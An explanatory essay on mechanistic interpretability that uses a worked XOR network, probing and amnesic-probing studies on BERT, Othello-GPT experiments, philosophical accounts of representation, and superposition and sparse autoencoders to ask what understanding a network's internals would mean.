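# What it would mean to understand a neural network's internal representations and mechanisms

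## What is inside a trained network, and why is full access to it not understanding?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for the words of a sentence. It multiplies and adds these numbers in many small steps to produce other numbers as output. A training program sets the constants, rather than a person writing them by hand. It starts from random values and repeatedly makes small changes until the outputs come close to the examples in a dataset. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks of this kind.

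Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight in it, run it on any input and record each intermediate number. Even so, nobody can fully explain how a large network produces its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that works on this problem. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines it as reverse engineering a network from its learned weights down to algorithms that a human can interpret. The definition makes the requirements for success seem more settled than they are.

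### Weights, activations, layers

The adjustable constants are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes on the way from input to output are its activations, which are computed anew for each input. Photographs of a cat and a dog produce different activations from the same weights.

The network computes in layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias (which counts among the weights), and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's own activation. A common choice of function is relu, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged (relu(z) = max(0, z)). The function must be nonlinear, because otherwise any stack of layers would be equivalent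 to a single layer. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has one activation per token.

The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that the layers between input and output are called "hidden layers" because the training examples specify what the last layer must produce but not what any earlier layer should do. The learning algorithm determines how those earlier layers are used, which is a good part of why they are hard to understand even with full access to the network.

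Large language models use a layout called the transformer. Its layers share a running list of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In the notation of the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a layer takes the stream h, computes h′ = h + Attn(h), and then passes on h′ + MLP(h′). The attention part, Attn, mostly moves information between token positions. The MLP part transforms each position separately, using the neurons described above: one set of weights, a nonlinear function such as relu, then another set of weights.

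### A network small enough to read

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two hidden neurons:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

*Deep Feedforward Networks* uses this network as its worked example. It has nine parameters: four weights of 1 from the inputs to the hidden neurons, two hidden biases (0 and −1), two output weights (1 and −2) and an output bias of 0. There are only four possible inputs, so one can run the network on all of them.

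| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. This function is exclusive or (XOR), and a network without the hidden layer cannot compute it; the best it can do is output 0.5 every time. The hidden neuron h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 stays at 0 unless both are on. The output equals h1, minus 2 when both inputs are on, which makes it 0 in that case.

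The pair (h1, h2) is also a point in a plane with one axis per neuron, called the layer's activation space. The four inputs land on only three points, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both go to the point (1, 0), so no later layer can recover which input was on. Neither neuron alone is high when exactly one input is on and low otherwise, but the combination h1 − 2·h2 is. A fixed weighted combination of neurons like this one picks out a direction in activation space. In larger networks, researchers often find that they can read a property along a direction even when no single neuron tracks it.

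A person who has the sentence "exactly one input is on" can give the output without doing the arithmetic, and can recognise the same function in another network whose weights look quite different. The sentence adds no data, because the nine weights already determine everything in the table.

That second benefit is limited because the sentence describes what the network does, not how it does it. The network relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1) gives the same four outputs, so the sentence is true of it too, but it doesn't work by counting and correcting. One neuron is active for "x1 on, x2 off" and the other for the reverse. The sentence also relies on an assumption about which inputs matter. When both inputs are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, and it isn't clear what "on" would mean.

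*Deep Feedforward Networks* says that gradient descent, the usual training method, could find this solution or an equivalent one, but usually would not find one this clean, with only whole numbers. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, a technical report devoted to this one function, quotes an older remark that one could almost write a book about the process of solving XOR.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks built by hand to run as general-purpose computers, in which every weight has a known function. It notes that a trained network that computes the same thing may have its neurons permuted, rescaled and entangled, and it treats the number of possible orderings (H! for H hidden neurons) as a fundamental limit on interpreting a network after training. But reordering seems to be the least of these problems. Swapping h1 and h2 along with their weights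 only exchanges the labels in the account above. Doubling everything that goes into h2 and halving its output weight still leaves h2 marking "both on", with a 2 instead of a 1. Entanglement is the hard part, because then no single neuron has a function that can be described in a phrase.

### Two different things to decode

A network's "internal data" can mean its stored weights or the activations it computes for each input. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program, which a computer can run but a human can hardly read, and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. Decoding activations means working out from the state (2, 1) that both inputs are on, while decoding weights means working out from the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 what the network will do with any input.

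Most existing tools work on activations, so someone has to run the network on chosen inputs before there is anything to interpret. *Weight Oracles* (2026) calls such tools fundamentally reactive for this reason. The alternative is to read the weights without running the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model this task, with the weights written out as text, and compares it to reading a program rather than observing a computation, as the usual methods do.

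Weights do hold recoverable information. *Weight Oracles* cites work from 2020 in which simple statistics of the weights predicted a network's performance with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is perfect), without running the network on any data. But such predictions don't explain how the network works. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) take a more direct approach in *Circuit Insights*. Their tool WeightLens interprets parts of a network from their learned weights alone, and it matched or beat existing methods on parts whose role does not depend on context. For the interactions between components, they built a second tool, CircuitLens, which looks at how activations arise.

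The two tasks depend on each other. Olah gives the example of a line of code, y = x + 5, which means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight sets how one activation affects another, and a reader can only interpret it by knowing what both activations represent. The weight of −2 in the small network means "cancel the count" only because h2 means "both on".

Cataloguing a network's activations instead of studying its weights is impractical because the catalogue needs a row for every possible combination of inputs, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Two on-off inputs give four rows, and a hundred give about 10^30. Olah argues that reverse engineers of ordinary software avoid this problem because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input, and that a network's weights, even hundreds of billions of them, are a finite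 description too.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's ongoing computation, that the network is thought to represent internally. In the small network, "both inputs are on" is a feature, and h2 represents it. Researchers use the word in somewhat different ways. Barez and colleagues use it for the geometric structure itself, such as a direction in activation space, when its activation both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it.

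Olah admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. To count only properties that people can articulate would rule out features that humans don't understand. To count any function of the input would let in too much, since "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". He leans towards the independent units into which a representation decomposes, and he also floats the idea that features are the things to which a network would ideally give a neuron each, if it had enough neurons. (Many researchers think that it does not have enough, and that networks pack several features into shared neurons, an arrangement known as superposition.)

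Whether to look for features in single neurons or in directions depends partly on which part of the network one is studying. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from other directions in the layers that use it. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the residual stream, where no operation singles out the axes and a feature may lie along any direction.

A circuit is a part of the network's computation that someone claims produces a given behaviour. In a diagram of a circuit, the nodes are components or features, and the arrows show how information flows between them. In the two-neuron network, the circuit for XOR is the whole network. If we added a third hidden neuron with an output weight of 0, that neuron would not be part of the circuit. Barez and colleagues note that some researchers look for the smallest set of components that can reproduce a capability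 across a set of test questions, while others trace how features combine to produce the answer to a single question.

In an intervention, researchers change an internal value while the network runs and observe the effects downstream. Holding h2 at 0 changes the outputs for the four inputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the network now counts the 1s in its input instead of computing XOR. This is good evidence that h2 does the correcting. Interventions can also mislead. Forcing h2 to 1 on the input (0, 1) gives an output of −1, but this comes from an internal state, (1, 1), that none of the four inputs ever produces. Researchers may learn little about how a network normally works from its behavior in such a state.

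### Access without understanding

The code that trains a network is short. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fits everything needed to train and run a small language model of the GPT type into 200 lines of plain Python, and says that everything else is efficiency. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, put the code for a network that learns to recognise objects at under 100 lines. They teach that code to students, who understand it. They can also inspect every weight and every activation of the trained result. And yet neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog. (They suspect that a network which copes with a complicated world may not admit any short description.)

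Researchers who study neural networks have better working conditions than those in any natural science. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that measurements on a network are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can intervene at any point to any precision. They compare this researcher to a physicist who has perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles and can move each atom at will. On their account, the researcher still lacks the set of variables in which the computation makes sense. These variables, called features, are generally neither neurons nor weights, and researchers have to posit them and then look for them. Progress is partial, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes the research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks.

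The short training code doesn't help much, because the same lines would train the two-neuron network to compute "both inputs are on" or "at least one input is on" if someone changed the four examples. The code doesn't contain a counter or a correction. Barez and colleagues make the general point that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

The philosophical essay *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) disputes that anything is missing. It argues that neural networks owe their abilities to the ambiguity of natural language, and that looking for rules behind them is a mistake. It also says it makes no sense to ask why neuron x gives result y, or how it influences decision z. This seems too strong as a general claim, because we can ask why h2 is at 1 and answer that both inputs are on. Some neurons in a large language model may well have no comparable answer, but we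 would have to look inside the model to find that out.

Three questions remain for any network too big to tabulate. The first is what its internal states represent. With four inputs, one can read the meaning of h2 off the table, but with billions, a researcher needs a criterion for distinguishing a state that represents something from one that merely tends to occur alongside it. The second is how the network transforms those states into one another, and how much of that an explanation has to include. The third is what would count as a complete explanation. Even for the network with nine weights, the answer depended on whether anyone cared about an input of 0.5.

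## When does an internal state represent something?

In machine learning, "representation" often refers to any activation between input and output, which makes it trivially true that a network has representations. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for a state that stands in for something and guides behaviour because it does. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age but don't represent it in this narrower sense, because nothing in the tree uses them to track its age.

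Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the narrower sense into three criteria for a pattern of activations. The pattern must carry information about some property of the input, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Many philosophers already accept these conditions, and Harding asks what experiment would check each one, without offering them as a full theory of representation.

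Her running example is BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words and then tuned to judge grammar. Suppose it rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion can only be true if BERT represents parts of speech.

### Information, and what a probe can establish

Harding measures information as mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations h. If the four inputs to the two-neuron XOR network are equally likely, the neuron h2 carries 0.81 bits about whether both inputs are on, which is all the uncertainty there is about that property. It also carries 0.31 bits about whether x1 is on, since x1 must be on whenever h2 is active. Few people would say that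 h2 represents x1, but it still meets the information criterion, which rules out little besides states that vary independently of the property.

In a large network nobody can work out this quantity directly, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. They run the network on many sentences, record the activations for each word, and pair them with the correct label, such as "noun" or "verb". The probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights and converts the results into probabilities. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes giving the right label a low probability. The researchers then test the probe on examples it hasn't seen. The expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a lower expected loss guarantees more mutual information.

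But the matrix is part of the probe, not the network. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron to the XOR network, h3 = relu(x1), and give it an output weight of 0. A probe can now read x1 perfectly from the hidden layer. It couldn't before, because the original hidden layer mapped (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point. The network's outputs haven't changed, so the probe shows only that the experimenter can recover x1.

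Activations preserve most of the input, so a probe with enough neurons of its own may itself learn to compute the property. One safeguard is to compare the result with that of a probe on an untrained network. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between decoding and representation to current work on language models. If a probe predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer represents refusal.

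### Use, and the attempt to make BERT forget grammar

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, we can remove it and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Harding adds that the removal should leave other information intact and that performance should get worse in the expected way. If we remove the information about whether a subject is singular or plural, a model completing "the man with the children" should no longer reliably choose "is" over "are". If it switches to "was" and "were" instead, its predictions are worse, but we haven't learned whether it uses the information about singular and plural.

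Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this kind of test on BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict part of speech, found the directions in activation space that it relied on, and removed those directions from the activations. They repeated this with new linear probes until none could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the step where BERT predicts a word. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

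Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, found by comparing the average activation for that label with the average for the rest. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which is about 94% before anything is removed because the word to predict is visible in the input in this version of the test.

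| Property | Removal method | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 fine labels | Repeated projection (Elazar and colleagues) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| | Repeated projection (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 coarse labels | Repeated projection (Elazar and colleagues) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
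| | Mean projection | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Start of a phrase | Repeated projection (Elazar and colleagues) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | Repeated projection (Elazar and colleagues) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe's high accuracy in detecting a property does not show that the model uses that property. Phrase boundaries are the clearest example. A probe detected the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance.

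Much of the damage in the original part-of-speech experiment seems to have been a side effect of removing so many directions. In the 2025 repetition, the old method removed 765 directions for the fine labels, and removing 765 random ones did even more harm. Mean projection needed to remove only 45. With the gentler methods, BERT lost 23 to 29 percentage points for the fine labels and 4 to 7 for the coarse ones, while removing the same number of random directions did almost nothing. So BERT does use part-of-speech information at this stage, but much less than the first experiment suggested.

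The model also uses part-of-speech information unevenly. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed the coarse labels by mean projection, accuracy fell from 80% to zero on conjunctions and from 88% to 21% on determiners such as "the", but it didn't fall on verbs. Elazar and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they hid the target words from BERT. In the sentences they inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect if the model had lost information about which positions call for a function word.

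If researchers remove information and find no sign that the network used it, that result applies only to the place where they removed it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have already used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, reports that removing part of speech from one layer at a time had only mild effects up to layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers. All three methods also remove only the information that a linear probe can find. The network's later layers are not linear, so they may still use information that remains.

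### Being wrong

A state that carries no information about a property doesn't represent it, so it can't misrepresent it either. Misrepresentation requires a state that normally tracks the property but has the wrong value on this occasion, causing the rest of the network to process the input as something it isn't. Harding's test starts from a failure, in this case the sentence about waltzes. One shifts the activations until the probes output "noun", leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it does, the mistaken part of speech caused the error. This excludes cases like the tree rings, which can mislead a botanist but can't be wrong themselves.

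Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate the criterion in a weaker form. It requires only that copying activations from an input with the property into a run on an input without it makes the model predictably respond to the second input as if it had the property. Such swaps are much easier to carry out, but Harding worries that using them assumes the copied state correctly represented its own input, which is part of what the researcher wanted to find out.

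Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects this criterion and requires instead that the information enable robust behaviour and that the state play a causal role in producing that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto on which only the highways are correct. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, so accuracy and error don't by themselves explain success and failure. That seems right, but it doesn't count against Harding's criterion as she states it, because the map can still be wrong, and is wrong about the side streets.

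### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on an 8 × 8 board. The players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated legal games. It received each game as a list of moves ("E3", "D3" and so on), with one token for each of the 60 playable squares and no information about rules, colours or a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

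The network could have memorised its training games, so Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. When they tested the new copy on games with any of the four openings, it still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Yetman uses this result to argue against the idea that such networks are look-up tables, since a table can return only what is stored in it.

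The first results on whether the network's internal state carried information about the board were mixed. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on a randomised network. A probe with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on the same layer of the randomised network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

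Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network codes each square by whether the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by colour, which the earlier probes had been trained to predict. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for one trained on black, white and empty. Players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine "mine or yours" with whose turn it is. This combination is an exclusive or, which no linear probe can compute.

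To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until their probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise partly restore the original board from earlier activations. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues reduced it to 0.10 by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and to 0.02 when they pushed a square towards "empty".

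These edits replace information instead of deleting it, and I think they are better evidence than a fall in accuracy. Almost any damage can make a network worse, but it is hard to see how damage would make it produce the legal moves for one particular altered board. The method even worked for boards that no legal game could reach.

The same edits also provide evidence about misrepresentation. They make the network's internal board wrong about the game in progress, and the network then chooses moves that fit the edited board instead of the real one. This satisfies Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of the criterion. Harding's stricter test requires mistakes the network makes without intervention, and there are few to study because it chooses an illegal move only once in 10,000. Li and colleagues also trained a version on human championship games, which chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time. If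 correcting that version's internal board made those moves legal, Othello-GPT would pass Harding's test too.

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board explains only part of how it chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, every empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the represented board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average. The researchers suggest that the network has several circuits for choosing moves.

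In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy at recovering the board without supervision, and similar board features across the models. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one small network. Recovering the board is evidence that the models contain information about it, but doesn't show that they use that information.

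Ordinary language has no game board to check against, so the evidence there is less direct. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who tested a language model's answers without changing its internal states. They gave the model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but kept the distances between colours the same, and 13% when they shuffled the pairings randomly. Yetman takes this as a sign that the model had learned the structure of the colour space, but grants that success on new inputs doesn't prove it.

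### What makes a state about one thing and not another?

Suppose a state passes all three tests for a property. Philosophers still disagree about why it has that content.

One answer is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) treats Fred Dretske's work as the most sustained attempt to build representation out of information in this way. This account has difficulty explaining how a state can be wrong. Suppose a state in Othello-GPT becomes active when square E6 is mine, and also in a few confusing positions where E6 is empty. Its reliable cause is "E6 is mine, or this is one of the confusing positions", so if the state represents that whole condition, it is never wrong. Dretske replied that only the causes at work during learning fix the content, so a state can be wrong when something else causes it later. It is difficult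 to say when an animal's learning period ends, but Othello-GPT's ends when training stops and the weights stay fixed. However, the confusing positions may well have occurred during training too, in which case the content includes them and the state's activity in them still doesn't count as an error.

Another answer is that a state's content depends on what the system does with it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's claim that content "is and must be a function of its function in the system". This view fits the intervention experiments well. The objection is that a state's role inside the system may not determine what it refers to outside the system. One could invent a game with sixty bowls of counters and no board, whose legal sequences of moves match Othello's exactly. A network trained on it could end up with the same weights as one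 trained on Othello, and nothing in the internal roles of its states would make them about discs rather than counters. Some defenders add a causal link to settle what the states refer to, and others expand the role to include the state's relations to things outside the system. Harding avoids the problem by fixing the task in advance and asking only about properties of the inputs.

A third answer is that representation depends on function. A thermometer's reading and a rock's temperature both vary with the weather, but *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes that it is natural to say only the thermometer has the function of representing it. For a trained network, the function would come from training. The philosopher Shea has developed a theory of this kind, in which a state's content depends on relations that the system exploits in performing a function. Shea holds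 that processes such as natural selection and learning explain why such systems arise.

A problem with this view is that history matters even when it makes no difference to behaviour. If someone drew weights at random and happened to get exactly those of Othello-GPT, every probe and every edit would give the same result, yet the new network's states would have no content. A defender can accept this, because on this view content is supposed to explain why a network's success is no accident, and the random network's success is an accident. Harding raises a more practical difficulty. Language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and also pick up tasks from their prompts without any change to their weights, so it isn't obvious which of these gives a state its function.

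Finally, one can hold that states represent only for someone who interprets them, as a thermometer represents the temperature for the person reading it. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant applies theories of how scientific models represent to language models as wholes. He concludes that they directly represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers have constructed, and not the world. For internal states, one objection is that this view seems to give the interpreter too much freedom. Li and colleagues interpreted a network's states as representing Othello squares as black or white, but the network turned out to use different categories. The reply is that a good interpretation has to predict what happens under intervention, which limits the interpreter's choice. Harding also leaves the interpreter some say, since she thinks how much evidence is enough depends on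 what one wants to explain.

It may sometimes be indeterminate which of two properties a network represents. In Othello, a disc is "mine" exactly when the last move to place or flip it came an even number of moves before the present one, apart from the four starting discs and turns where a player has to pass. The first description is about the board and the second is about the list of moves. Outside those exceptions they always agree, so no probe could tell them apart, and any edit that changes one changes the other. Harding accepts that this indeterminacy is possible when two properties can't be separated.

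## Into which parts should a network be divided?

To test whether a pattern of activations represents something, a researcher must first pick out the pattern. With Othello-GPT, researchers could use the game board to decide what to look for. They have no such guide for a language model trained on a large share of the internet. They have to decide what the model's parts are before asking what any of them represents, and they have tried at least five kinds of parts.

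| Part | What it is | What a researcher needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One axis of a layer's activation space | Only the network |
| Direction | A fixed weighted combination of neurons | A property to look for, with labelled examples |
| Dictionary item | One of many directions that an added network learns without labels | A trained sparse autoencoder |
| Subspace or curve | A shape of several dimensions, in which position carries meaning | A method for finding the shape |
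| Weight component | A simple matrix that adds up with others to give the network's weights | A trained decomposition of the weights |

Researchers divide a network to make it easier to describe. If only a handful of parts matter for any one input, and each has a description that holds wherever it is active, a researcher can explain a computation in a few sentences. Ideally, two researchers who use the same method would also get the same parts.

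### The neuron for cats and cars

The field started with neurons, the axes along which ReLU acts. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes the original project of mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Many of its neurons had clear roles, such as detecting curves. Others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several things with nothing obvious in common.

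The best-known polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the explanation that much of the field came to accept: as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature, and the neuron came to respond to both by chance. Such neurons make circuits hard to trace, because a strong weight from this neuron to a later one could carry information about cats or about cars.

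### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that its activation space is a plane, and has to store three features. We can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

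Each active feature adds its direction to the layer's activations. A later layer computes a value for each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the three computed values are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A relu turns the negative values into zero, so the later layer recovers all three features' values exactly from two numbers.

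If the first two features are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the relu, each active feature reads as half its true strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, about one in a hundred of the inputs that activate any feature will activate more than one, compared with more than half if each is active half the time. So superposition suits features that are rarely active, and most of the things a text or picture could be about are absent from any particular one.

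Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tighter arrangement, with five concepts in two neurons. Five evenly spaced directions are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature reads as 0.31 on each of its neighbours, and the ReLU needs a negative bias to remove this. If the two features on either side of a third are both active, their sum points along the third direction, which reads as 0.62, while the two active features read as 0.19 each. The blog's example is a network that receives "dog" and "heart" and interprets them as "apple".

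Superposition also predicts that features sharing a neuron need not be related in meaning. In the three-feature layer, the second neuron has a value of 0.87 for the second feature and −0.87 for the third, whatever those features mean. If the directions had been assigned to other features, those features would share the neuron instead. If superposition explains the cat-and-car neuron, we can learn almost nothing from its pairing of cats with cars, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study them.

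However, a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the simplest, a layer has two neurons and only two features, whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

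### Dictionaries

If superposition is common, the parts of a network are directions, and a layer holds far more of them than it has neurons. A probe can find a direction for a property that someone has thought of and labelled, while sparse autoencoders are meant to find directions without labels.

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x, computes a long list of item strengths f, and uses them to produce a reconstruction x̂:

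f = relu(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, with one direction per item. There may be many times more items than neurons. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases b and c to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many items at once, and λ sets how strongly. Training also limits the length of the columns, since otherwise it could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. Later designs often replace the penalty with a rule that only a fixed number of the strongest items may be active.

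The first results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. A human rater then scored samples of neurons and dictionary items, on a scale up to 14, by how well he could explain them. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater could form no hypothesis, and the median item scored 12. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also applied the method to an image model. It split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret, and found curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron search had missed.

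But the dictionaries leave a good deal out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model's predictions get when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. They usually got as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert worse predictions into computing power accurately. The estimate is also two years old. Still, it shows why a reconstruction with a small squared error may lack much of what the model uses.

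A more basic problem is that there is no single dictionary to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same activations by moving items from a larger one into a smaller one. Some could replace items already there, while others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. But the larger dictionary's items were not all basic parts either. A second autoencoder, trained on the dictionary directions themselves, broke many of them down into simpler ones. An item for "Einstein", for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

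The three-feature layer shows how the loss can produce such an item. When the first two features are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three true directions needs two items at strength 1 to reconstruct this, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A fourth item pointing along (0.5, 0.87) can reconstruct it alone, with a penalty of λ. The layer stores only three features, but if the first two coincide often, adding an item for their combination can lower the loss. A bigger dictionary has room for more of these combinations.

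The items an autoencoder learns depend on the random numbers from which its training starts, as well as on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only those numbers and kept the size, the data and the language model the same. With about 131,000 items trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the items were shared between runs. Autoencoders with the penalty shown above were more stable than ones that keep a fixed number of items. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activation space, but shouldn't be taken for a list of the features that the model truly uses.

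Individual items in a dictionary can pass the tests for representation, because intervening on an item may have just the effect we would expect from its label. But the fact that a dictionary contains an item for X doesn't show that X is one of the network's parts. High interpretability scores don't show this either, since the usual summary scores may not distinguish features that a network learned from ones that an autoencoder finds in a network with random weights.

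Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026) describes the disappointment that followed. Different teams that mapped the same model reported different results. An item that researchers labelled "God" might turn out to be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

### Shapes with more than one dimension

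A dictionary item varies only in strength, which places its values along a line, and some properties don't fit on a line. The days of the week form a cycle, so Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday, but a single direction would have to put the ends of the week far apart. A network could instead put day number k at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)) on a circle, where moving two days forward is the same rotation from every starting day.

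Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in several language models. When they moved a model's activations to a different position on the circle as it answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, its answers changed accordingly. A dictionary of single directions could describe the days-of-the-week circle with seven items, one for each day. It would reconstruct the activations well but would not record that the items belong together or what order they come in. On the view that a feature can be more than a single direction, the whole circle is one part and each day is a position on it.

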